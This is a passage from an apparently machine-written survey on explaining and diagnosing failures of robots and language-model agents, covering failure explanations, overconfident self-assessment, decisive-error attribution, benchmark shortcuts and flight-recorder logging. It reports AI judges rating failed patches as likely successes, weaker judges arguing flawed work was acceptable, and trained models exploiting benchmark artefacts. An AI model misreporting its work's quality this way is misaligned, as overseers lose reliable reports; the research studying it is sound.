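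In a second study, with 41 people, the generated explanations improved fault-finding about as much as the handwritten ones. For remedies, the advantage of generated explanations over no explanation just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The groups were too small to show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good. The team also picked the best of the ten versions by its accuracy on the same office runs that the participants saw, which favours the network.

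The network generates explanations word by word, but it had learned explanations for only six causes of failure. In effect, it sorts each failure into one of six classes and outputs the matching sentence. For a seventh cause, it would output one of those six sentences or a garbled mixture of them.

### From sensor data to a corrected plan

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, avoided a fixed set of sentences by giving GPT-4, a general language model, a text record of the failed run. Their system works in five steps:

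1. At each moment, software identifies the objects in the camera image, estimates their states and positions relative to one another, and labels any sounds.
2. It keeps the moments at which the scene changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal, and turns each one into a few lines of text.
3. It makes a shorter summary that contains only the final moment of each subgoal, such as "put pot in sink".
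4. GPT-4 goes through this short summary and judges whether the robot achieved each subgoal. At the first failure, it receives the longer text up to that point and has to give the cause. If the robot achieved every subgoal but the task still failed, GPT-4 receives the plan and the final scene and looks for an error in the plan.
5. GPT-4 writes a new plan from the explanation, the final scene and the goal, and the software matches each step to an action the robot can carry out.

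In one simulated run, a robot had to boil water. The short summary showed that no pot was on the burner at 44 seconds. The longer text also mentioned the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, followed by an empty gripper. From this, GPT-4 answered that the robot had dropped the pot on the way.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated failures. For failures in carrying out a plan, human evaluators judged 88.4% of the explanations correct and informative, and 79.1% of the tasks succeeded when the robot replanned with the explanation, compared with 41.9% without it. For errors in the plan itself, the explanation raised the success rate from 56.1% to 80.7%. These improvements are better evidence than the evaluators' approval, because a plausible but wrong explanation would seldom lead to a plan that works. However, they don't show how much of the benefit came from the stated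 cause and how much from the extra facts about the run that came with it.

The simulator also supplied perfect information about which objects were present and their states. On 30 recordings of a real robot arm, where the software had to detect objects itself, 68.8% of the explanations for execution failures were correct. Without sound, 50% were. The percentages imply 16 such failures, so the difference is three recordings. The team did not test corrected plans on the real robot.

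In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, specifically to explain robot failures. Training needs many failures with known causes, so the team altered successful demonstrations in a simulator so that they failed. Their program could leave the gripper open, loosen its grip halfway, shift or rotate the arm's target position, omit a rotation, change the order of actions or swap the target object. Because the program had introduced the fault, it could write the correct explanation automatically. It produced about 49,000 pairs of pictures and questions from 79 tasks.

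AHA takes as input a grid of still images, with one row for each camera and one column for each stage of the task. It first classifies the current step as completed or not, then gives a reason for any failure, such as the gripper having the wrong roll angle. On the real recordings from the REFLECT project, it classified 64.3% of cases correctly, compared with 57.1% for GPT-4o with five worked examples. Another language model rated how well the explanations matched the reference answers. AHA scored 0.465, slightly higher than GPT-4o, which scored 0.418 with the examples and 0.438 without them.

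AHA's feedback was more useful than these ratings suggest. Over 30 trials, ten on each of three planning tasks, robots succeeded 11 more times with AHA's feedback than with GPT-4o's, a gain of 36.7 percentage points. In another system, where the model only checked whether each step was complete, AHA raised success by just 5% over GPT-4V. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the seven kinds of failure it was trained on. Both projects are now mainly of historical interest, because general vision-language models have improved greatly since 2024.

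### Explaining the robot from outside

A vision-language model that explains a robot's failure from video has no information about why the policy acted as it did. It could report that the robot in MIND's example missed the bowl, but not whether perception or timing was at fault. In REFLECT's real-world recordings, a person steered the arm and staged the failures, so there was no policy to explain.

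An outside view is often enough for someone who only wants to get the robot going again. One of REFLECT's robots failed to fetch an egg because the fridge was closed, and anyone who knows the cause can open the door. But an engineer who wants to keep the mistake from recurring needs to know why the policy reached for a closed fridge.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference by classifying robot failures. The researchers ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on. One annotator watched the failures and sorted them by instruction. The percentages are shares of each model's failing instructions.

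| Kind of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding, such as taking the wrong bowl when told "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure, such as taking a can when told to take the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment: right target, but the wrong distance or force | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning: the robot abandons the second part of the task | 5% | 7% |

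The annotator couldn't observe the causes inside the policy that the names "misunderstanding" and "perception failure" suggest. When a robot took the wrong object, the failure counted as a misunderstanding if the instruction described the object by its position, and as a perception failure if the instruction named the object. A policy that ignored its instructions could produce both kinds of failure. The categories are still useful for deciding what help the robot needs, which is what the researchers wanted them for.

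### Correcting a policy in one sentence

Kwon and colleagues argue that a short verbal correction can fix only execution misalignment, because the robot already has the right target and plan. In their method, a person watches a failed run and writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts this into a direction, a size and a time window. The software then adds a small push δ to the action a that the policy outputs at each moment t:

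corrected action = aₜ + δₜ.

The push grows from zero to its peak and shrinks back to zero within the window. "More" means a peak of 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows. The policy's learned parameters stay the same, and the policy never receives the sentence.

The team tried this on a real arm after moving its base, which made the policy miss its grasps. In each of two tests with a familiar object, one sentence of correction per series of ten trials raised the number of successes from 10 to 30 out of 30. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. The arm failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, as the classification predicted.

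In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves and did not compare them with retrying without one, so some recoveries may be luck. When they applied one correction to all 50 runs of a microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successful runs to fail.

Kwon and colleagues also showed the videos to GPT-5 mini and asked it to write the corrections. Its corrections fixed none of the failures, even with up to ten attempts at each. They conclude that people contribute a sense of how large the error was and when it happened. But they tested only one small model with a simple prompt, and later results with stronger models and better evidence were very different.

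### When the policy cannot use the explanation

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) examines what happens when the explanation goes to the policy itself. In the main simulated tests, an unknown drift shifted every motion command by a fixed amount, so the robot's hand might keep moving too far left. A reasoning agent, usually the language model Claude Opus 5.5, looked at recent camera images and a table comparing the commanded motion with the actual motion. It then described the correction in words, such as "push right, slightly".

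The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded with a policy called Fast-WAM. The constant drift was the same in every run, while the random drift varied between runs.

| | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 9 | 42 | 96 |
| Feedback added to the policy's instruction | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Agent's estimate subtracted from the commands | 84 | 93 | 93 |
| Policy trained to read the feedback | 87 | 84 | 89 |

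Adding the feedback to the instruction made the robot perform worse, although subtracting the agent's estimate directly in software restored most of the lost performance. Without training on such feedback, the policy changed its motion when feedback was added, but it moved the same way when the feedback was reversed. It had learned to follow instructions such as "turn on the stove", but not to connect "push right, slightly" with a movement.

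Zhang and colleagues taught the policy that connection by running it under drift, correcting its planned movements with the agent's estimates, and training it to produce the corrected movements when it received the matching feedback. They also paired the same situation with different feedback and different corrected movements, so the policy could not infer the correction from the scene alone. After training, it reversed its motion when the feedback reversed. However, performance without drift fell from 96% to 89% because the agent sometimes reported drift anyway.

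Even a correct instruction can fail if it comes too late. When the user changed the task after the robot had started, the trained policy completed the new task in 7% of runs, because the robot was in a position it had never had to start from. Making the robot retrace its movements before following the new instruction raised the success rate to 91%.

These results are more favorable to language models than those of Kwon and colleagues, but the agent had an easier problem. Its prompt included a warning that the commands might drift, and the motion table showed the effect in numbers. A model given only the table, without images, still raised success to 78% under constant drift and 76% under random drift. Most of the useful evidence was therefore in the robot's record of its movements, which a person watching a video doesn't have.

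### Failures the car has not noticed

A person supervising an automated car may have only seconds to act and no explanation to rely on. In a *silent failure*, the car gives no warning or explanation because it has not detected its own error. It can still continuously display what it has detected and its planned path, so that the driver has a chance to spot the mistake.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. The simulated car steered and braked by itself, but the driver had to supervise it. One group had no display. The other groups saw graphics over the view of the road, with boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line for its planned path, or both. For each driver, the car failed without warning six times, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The only clue on the display was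 a missing box or a green line running through the hazard.

Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers without a display (the average rating was 5.2). They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path, possibly because the fuller display was too cluttered. The path mainly affected trust. Compared with no display, trust was 15.5 points higher with the path alone and 20.8 points higher with both. Trust scores ranged from 0 to 91 and averaged about 46.

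The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more. A further analysis found an indirect benefit. All three displays were associated with greater awareness, which was in turn associated with more successful takeovers. That is encouraging, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time. There were also only 12 drivers per display, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. The paper is also inconsistent about night driving, reporting lower awareness in its results and higher awareness in its discussion.

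### Trust that the explanation has not earned

In Wang and colleagues' study, drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted the car more, although it failed in every test event and seeing the path did not significantly improve takeovers directly. Their trust may have been misplaced, or they may have valued a display that let them catch the car's mistakes. The displays showed the car's faulty view accurately, so the experiment doesn't measure how people respond to a wrong explanation.

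An earlier experiment separates confidence from performance more clearly. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, gave 45 people no explanation, an explanation that named only the failed action, or one that also described the surroundings. Both kinds of explanation made people more confident that they had identified the failed action and made finding a remedy seem easier. But Das and colleagues report better remedies only for explanations that described the surroundings, which gave people information they needed to solve the problem.

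Those explanations were incomplete, not false. A false one could do more harm because it can replace a person's own correct judgement. Suppose people find the right remedy in 60% of failures without help, and an explanation names the right cause in 31%, roughly the rate at which MIND's notes named the right type of failure for OpenVLA. If people always follow the explanation, their success rate falls to 31%. If they reject half of the wrong explanations and use their own judgement in those cases, it is

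0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.52,

which is still worse than having no explanation. With an explanation that is right 82% of the time, like those of the 2021 network, even people who follow it blindly do better than they would alone.

Whether people can reject a wrong explanation depends on what they can check. If a robot reports that a carton is too far away when it is within easy reach, they can see that something is wrong. They cannot see this when a robot wrongly reports that it is lost, and in the 2021 study, explanations helped novices most with internal faults of this kind. Giving the evidence along with the cause can help. REFLECT's explanation of the missing pot gave the time the robot dropped it, so a person could check that point in the recording.

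## Can a language-model agent tell that it failed, and where?

Unlike most of the robots described so far, a language-model agent can answer questions about its own work. After it repairs a program, its owner can ask whether the repair works and, if not, which step went wrong. The agent will nearly always give an answer, so researchers compare its answers with independently checked results.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse after trying. The two results are compatible because a model can predict that a question will be hard without being able to find the mistake in its answer.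 *POIROT* (2026), a method in which several agents assess one another's work, still starts from Huang et al.'s finding.

### Predicting success on software tasks

Agents do much longer tasks than answering single questions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems. Each task requires an agent to change an existing code base, on average by 107 lines in about four files. The *patch* (the set of changes) counts as working if it passes the tests. Three models did the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance of success. It made estimates before the work (from the task and the existing code), at three points during the work, and afterwards (from the finished patch).

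The judging copy could read and search files but not run code. It had the same training as the agent but had not done the work. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can assess another copy's work. It does not test whether the agent's own internal states would improve the estimate.

The table gives the average estimates, rounded, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate from the patch | Estimate after a search for bugs |
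|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All the estimates were far too high, and most barely separated good patches from bad ones. When the judges reviewed finished patches, they gave 72% of the failed ones at least a 70% chance of success.

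Asking several models would not have solved the problem, because all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks before starting work, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini overrated each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models preferred GPT's patches, which did succeed more often in the full set of tasks.

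### Why more information didn't help

For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it, even though the later judge had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the judge from what makes the task difficult. One task required a new dark-mode option in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the judge put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software, without looking it up. After reading the patch, which in fact failed, the judge found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%.

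The statistical support for this explanation is weak. None of the three differences is significant, and for GPT-5.2-Codex the 95% intervals overlap almost completely (0.50 to 0.75 before the work, 0.46 to 0.70 after it). Three independent differences would all point the same way by chance one time in four, and these three aren't independent, because the models worked on the same tasks. The results do show that reading the finished patch helped little in telling good work from bad.

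### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also prompted the judge to look for bugs before giving its estimate. One patch, which failed, was supposed to make a book identifier available in the online catalogue OpenLibrary. The ordinary judge found a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The judge prompted to look for bugs followed the data further, found that the function that builds the output would still omit the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

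This instruction reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual success rates across groups of similar estimates, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches rated 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The cost of each review rose from 23 to 52 cents.

But when most patches fail, lowering every estimate improves calibration even if the judge finds no bugs. So Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates fell further for failed patches than for successful ones. Claude's fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. This suggests that the search found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant. GPT's estimates fell by 12 and 11 points, so the search added almost no information about which patches were bad.

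For GPT, a simple formula worked better. *Platt scaling* converts each original estimate s into a new one,

1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

with a and b chosen to fit runs whose outcomes are already known. This cut the calibration error to 0.01, but the judge was no better at finding bad patches, since rescaling with a positive a leaves the AUROC at 0.58. Rescaled estimates tell a manager roughly how many patches will fail, which is useful for planning, but not which ones to inspect.

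### Confidence during the work

The judges in this experiment became less confident as they followed a run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which is below its actual success rate of 27%. This drop was mostly uninformative because estimates fell by similar amounts in runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

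In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempt 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task and had to estimate its chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC, but later rose slowly on tasks they failed, which undid the improvement. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model on these tasks, became much less overconfident.

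The two studies found opposite trends for Claude models. An agent in the middle of a task may judge its own work differently than a separate copy of the same model would. But Kaddour's judge also had instructions to watch for signs of confusion, and the studies used different tasks and model versions, so the results don't show which of these differences mattered.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may make better estimates, but greater ability doesn't guarantee this. Barkan and colleagues also tested models on 1,140 short programming tasks. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but there was no such trend in the GPT or Llama models. On the longer tasks, models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

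Another of their experiments shows how overconfidence can cost money. A model received nine offers of work, one after another, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. If its chance of success is p, accepting is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

dollars on average. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, which means that accepting everything would earn nothing. A model that puts its chance at 70% expects to make 40 cents each time and accepts.

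The models' decisions were broadly reasonable given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers and began to make a profit. It had mainly become more cautious. Its ability to tell which tasks it could do hardly improved, and its average estimate stayed above 50%. The stated estimates predicted what the models did, which is some reason to take them seriously, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model would admit a failure it had recognised.

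### The decisive error step

An agent that knows its run failed still has to find the step responsible. This is difficult because a long run usually contains several mistakes, many of them harmless. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the *decisive error step* as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ and replace the action at step t with a correct one. Everything before t stays the same and everything after it can change. If τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the resulting run, the decisive error step is

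t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

*Counterfactual replay* applies this definition directly by correcting one step, rerunning the rest and checking the outcome. Suppose an agent has to find out which region of a company had the highest sales in the first quarter of 2024. The right answer is South, but the agent answers North. The table shows its five steps and what happens when someone corrects each in turn. (The example is a simplified version, with invented details, of a case in the AgenTracer paper discussed below.)

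| Step | What the agent did | Corrected step | Outcome of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planned to find the sales file, add up sales by region and report the largest | The same plan, which has no mistake | North (wrong) |
| 2 | Opened the file for 2023 | Opens the file for 2024 | South (right) |
| 3 | Wrote a script that crashed | Writes a script that works | North (wrong) |
| 4 | Repaired the script and added up the sales | The same totals, which are correct for the file it has open | North (wrong) |
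| 5 | Answered "North" | Answers "South" | South (right) |

Correcting either step 2 or step 5 produces a success, so the decisive error step is step 2, the earlier one. The definition takes the earliest step because someone who knows the right answer can always produce a success by correcting the final answer, which here is step 5. The crash at step 3 is the most visible problem in the log, but fixing it doesn't change the outcome. In the original case, a small model read the log and blamed a similar code execution error, although the real cause was a file with the wrong date.

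The result of a replay depends on keeping each correction small. For example, if the corrector improved step 1 by adding "open the file for 2024" to the plan, the run would succeed and step 1 would count as the decisive error, even though the original plan was sound.

Luck is another problem, because language models don't do exactly the same thing every time. An agent that restarts from an early step may simply avoid its later mistake. Suppose the real error is at step 5 and reruns without any useful correction succeed 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of the four earlier replays succeeds by luck is

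1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59,

so a search that stops at the first success would more often than not blame the wrong step. Repeating each replay several times, and comparing it with uncorrected reruns from the same point, would reduce this risk but cost more.

### Finding the step by reading

Most diagnosis programs only read the log of a failed run, without rerunning any of it. To test such programs, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, was built by hand and has logs of up to 130 steps. The tasks are questions that often require searching the web or reading files.

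Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. They studied the logs and revisited websites but did not replay the runs, so the labels are their judgements about what a replay would show.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, the model that also powered the algorithm-built systems, to make the same judgements. When it received the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, it named the right step in 14.2%. These were the best scores for each task. Random guessing would score about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. The whole-log method did worse than guessing on steps, finding the right one in fewer than 9% of cases.

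Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer, and was close to zero for every method on logs of more than 90 steps. The answers were more useful as rough guides. On Magentic-One's logs, the whole-log method picked a step within five steps of the correct one in 43% of cases. Across all of these logs, every method also attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as the experts did. An engineer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though many of the individual diagnoses are wrong.

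### Training a model to find the step

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replay to train a diagnosis model. A program went through each failed run from the beginning. At each step, a language model with access to the right answer proposed a small correction, and the program reran the rest. The program stopped at the first correction that made the run succeed and labelled that step as decisive. The team also created failures by altering one step of a successful run and keeping the result if the run then failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

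The team then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to name the agent and step by reading the log. Half of its reward depended on naming the right agent, and the other half on how close it came to the right step t*. For a guess t, the step reward was

exp(−(t − t*)² / 2),

which is 1 for the exact step, about 0.61 for a miss by one step and 0.14 for a miss by two. Partial credit makes learning easier, since the model can improve before it finds any step exactly.

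The trained model found the right step in 20.7% of Magentic-One's 58 logs, whether or not it was given the correct answer to the task. Without the answer, Qwen3-8B had scored 3.4% without training, but Claude Sonnet 4, a general model with no such training, scored 19.0%, just one log fewer than the trained model. The training runs also included tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that Who&When uses too, so some of the test questions may have been familiar even though the logs were new.

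When the team gave the diagnoses to three multi-agent systems for further attempts, performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2%. Two established methods in which GPT-4.1 comments on the failed run did worse. With one of them, CRITIC, a system's accuracy on GAIA fell by about 5 points. This fits Huang's earlier finding that more reflection can do harm when the model gets no outside feedback on what went wrong.

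### Comparing the newer methods

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, compared several methods on Who&When, rerunning some and copying published scores for the rest. Their system, CHIEF, has a language model divide the log into subtasks, write down what each should have achieved, and work backwards from the failure. For every suspicious step, the model checks whether the error began there or came from an earlier step, and it dismisses errors that the agents later corrected. The paper calls this counterfactual attribution, although the model judges causes from the log without rerunning anything.

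The comparison includes three more methods. ECHO organises the log at several levels of detail and has several judges vote. GraphTracer is a trained model, like AgenTracer, but its training examples come from diagrams of how information passed between steps. FAMAS runs the task repeatedly and looks for statistical differences between the runs, without correcting individual steps.

The table shows the percentage of decisive steps each method found. The first number in each cell is for judges that were given the right answer to the task, and the second is for judges that were not.

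| Method | Magentic-One logs | Logs from algorithm-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2 / 4.2 | 19.1 / 19.1 |
| Whole log at once | 5.2 / 5.2 | 13.5 / 15.9 |
| One step at a time | 6.6 / 6.9 | 27.4 / 17.8 |
| ECHO | 28.1 / 26.8 | 28.8 / 27.2 |
| FAMAS | 41.4 / not reported | 23.8 / not reported |
| AgenTracer | 20.7 / 20.7 | 42.9 / 37.3 |
| GraphTracer | 28.6 / 28.0 | 50.0 / 44.4 |
| CHIEF | 29.3 / 29.3 | 52.0 / 45.6 |

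These methods are much better than the original ones, but they still miss most of the decisive steps in long logs. An agent examining its own work seldom knows the right answer, so the second number is more relevant to it. Small differences between methods mean little. For example, CHIEF leads AgenTracer on the Magentic-One logs by five runs out of 58. The methods also use different underlying models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each technique.

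FAMAS, which reruns the task, did best on the long logs but worse than several methods on the short ones. It also used nearly eight times as many tokens as CHIEF on the long logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has since claimed improvements of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over the previous best on the two groups of logs. The smaller gain, on the Magentic-One group, amounts to only two of its 58 logs.

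### Checking each step against rules

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to the assumption checks for robots. The system writes rules based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any company policy and the run so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. In one run, a shopping assistant looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx wrote a rule that recounted the options in the tool's output, and the count didn't match. A language model then uses the list of broken rules, with the evidence for each, to judge which step failed and what type of failure it was.

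Such a rule gives a reader something definite to check. But breaking a rule may be harmless, and some rules rely on a language model's judgement because a program cannot test them. The final judge may therefore ignore a violation if the rest of the run gives it reason to.

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx was on average 75% better than earlier work at finding the step where a run failed. This is a relative gain, so accuracy may still be low (going from 8% to 14% is also a gain of 75%). The result doesn't belong in the table above because AgentRx looks for a slightly different step, the first failure from which the agent never recovers. The team labelled 170 failed runs by this standard, including some from Who&When, and sometimes disagreed with the original labels. In one run, after the mistake that was originally labelled, the agent in charge recovered by handing the job from the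 web-browsing agent to the file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Some of the disagreement between diagnosis methods may therefore come from the labels.

*Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ErrorProbe, a system that doesn't rely on the log alone. It looks for local anomalies, traces the symptoms backwards and then has a team of agents test each suspected error by running tools. It adds an error pattern to its memory only if this test confirms it, so that one wrong diagnosis is less likely to cause more. Li and colleagues report that ErrorProbe clearly beat their comparison methods on Who&When and on AgenTracer's data, particularly at finding the step where the error occurred.

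### When the test gives the answer away

High scores on some newer benchmarks warrant caution. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three of them, including Who&When Pro, whose makers create failures by inserting an error into a run. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting program that scored each step separately, so it could not compare a claim with anything earlier in the log. On one group of 311 runs, the program found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, found it in 57.2%.

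The inserted errors apparently are worded differently from ordinary steps. In the same runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the faulty step, because of how the benchmark's makers had resumed the run. A rule that ignored the content of the text and picked the last step with any reasoning found the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When they added relevant reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. General models without this training lost at most 9 points. The trained models had apparently learned to find where the reasoning stopped rather than how to find a mistake.

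Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with failures that agents made on their own. A word-counting program that read only the current step scored 65.7% on the inserted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on the natural failures, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao's results cast doubt on scores from artificial failures, including those in part of AgenTracer's own test data. Xu and Gao did not examine the original Who&When, but its failures all arose naturally, so AgenTracer's results on it are better evidence of what AgenTracer can do.

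### Is the agent at fault, or the task?

Some failures have no faulty step because the agent did nothing wrong. The instructions may be ambiguous, or the program that grades the work may reject a correct answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a review of 57 recorded failures on OSWorld, a set of tasks that an agent performs on a computer. In eight, the grading program wrongly rejected a success, and in two others, the task was impossible as released. The other 47 were genuine failures.

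A judge that always blamed the agent would have been right in 82% of these cases without looking at any of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If two judges agree in a share p of cases and would agree in a share c by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With 92% agreement where chance would produce 52%, kappa is 0.40/0.48, or about 0.83. A judge that always blames the agent has a kappa of 0.

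Hu, Shukla and Huang, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built a system called AutoTriage to separate agents' errors from defects in software tasks. They tried three language models as judges, each working from text alone, with read access to the files, or in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) where it could run code and tests. GPT-5.2 Codex in the sandbox agreed best with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.833. Human judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.929.

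Weaker judges tended to attribute failures to the task rather than the agent. They produced plausible arguments that the agent's work was acceptable instead of finding what had gone wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar overconfidence, in which the judge also treated reasonable-looking work as correct. If developers use such a judge to remove tasks judged unfair from training, they will also remove some of the failures the agent could have learned from.

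### What running the work adds

A judge that only rereads a log can look for contradictions, but the log may lack the evidence needed to identify a failure. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the verdicts of a language model and a hand-written checking program with those of human reviewers on 120 completed computer tasks. The model, which read the agent's reasoning and actions and looked at screenshots, agreed with the reviewers on 95 tasks. The program agreed with them on 113. The program could inspect the application's final state, whereas the model often had to infer it from the screenshots.

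Some errors hardly show in a log. A research agent may confuse two units or accidentally train a model on its test data, and still report a believable number. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) therefore instructs its judge to rerun calculations that need little compute when a claim looks suspicious and reading cannot settle it.

The judges in Kaddour's experiment were not allowed to run anything, so that they couldn't look up the test results. Their overconfidence is therefore evidence about judging a patch by rereading it, and an agent that can test its patch may know considerably more. Access to a sandbox is not enough by itself, because a judge still has to choose a revealing test and interpret the result. Hu and colleagues found that how much a sandbox helped depended on the model. An agent that has misunderstood a request may also write tests with the same misunderstanding,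 which its patch will then pass.

A failed test at the end of a long run doesn't show which step caused the failure. Engineers can find that step by replaying the run with one step changed and the earlier ones left alone. To do this, they need an environment they can restore to an earlier state and a reliable way to grade the new outcome. AgenTracer's version also needs the right answer, which is usually available when developers are testing an agent but rarely when someone is using it for real work. If the agent has already sent an email or deleted a customer's file, engineers can replay the run only in a simulated copy, which may not behave as the real environment did.

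Replay also doesn't explain why the agent made the mistake. In the sales example, it shows that opening the 2023 file led to the wrong answer, but the agent might have ignored the year in the request or been misled by a badly named file. *ProbeAgent* (2026) proposes testing such explanations by building new tasks from ones the agent failed, changing the setting and checking whether the same error recurs. If the agent tends to ignore the year, it should open the wrong file again even when every file has a clear name.

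## Do logs and written reasoning show why a system failed?

An investigator who wants to know why an agent opened the wrong sales file can usually consult a log and a reasoning trace. A *log* records what the system received, what it did and what came back, with the time of each event. A complete log establishes what happened and in what order. The trace contains written reasons, which may or may not have influenced the action.

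Suppose the log shows that the agent listed a folder containing files for 2023 and 2024, then opened the 2023 file. So the 2024 file wasn't missing. In its written reasoning, the agent wrote that the 2023 figures are audited and therefore more reliable. A clearer instruction would prevent the error if that was the real reason, but may change nothing if the agent simply opens the first file in any list. The log can sometimes rule out a stated reason, for instance if it shows that the agent first read about the audit after opening the file. It can't confirm that the stated reason led to the choice, because the log would be the same either way.

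### Flight recorders for robots

Aircraft carry flight data recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash without depending on witnesses. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems in *The case for an ethical black box*. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one.

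The idea later became a draft open standard for social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and hospitals. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) describes a device or software module that securely records sensor data, actuator data (what the motors did) and control decisions. The control decisions are the most useful for diagnosis. If a robot bumps into someone its sensors had detected, the fault lies in the motors or brakes if the recorded decision was to stop, and in the decision-making software if it was to continue.

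Webb, Jirotka and colleagues are testing the recorder in a project called RoboTIPS, and they treat its data as one part of a wider investigation. The recorder would not show, for example, that a person had misunderstood where the robot was going.

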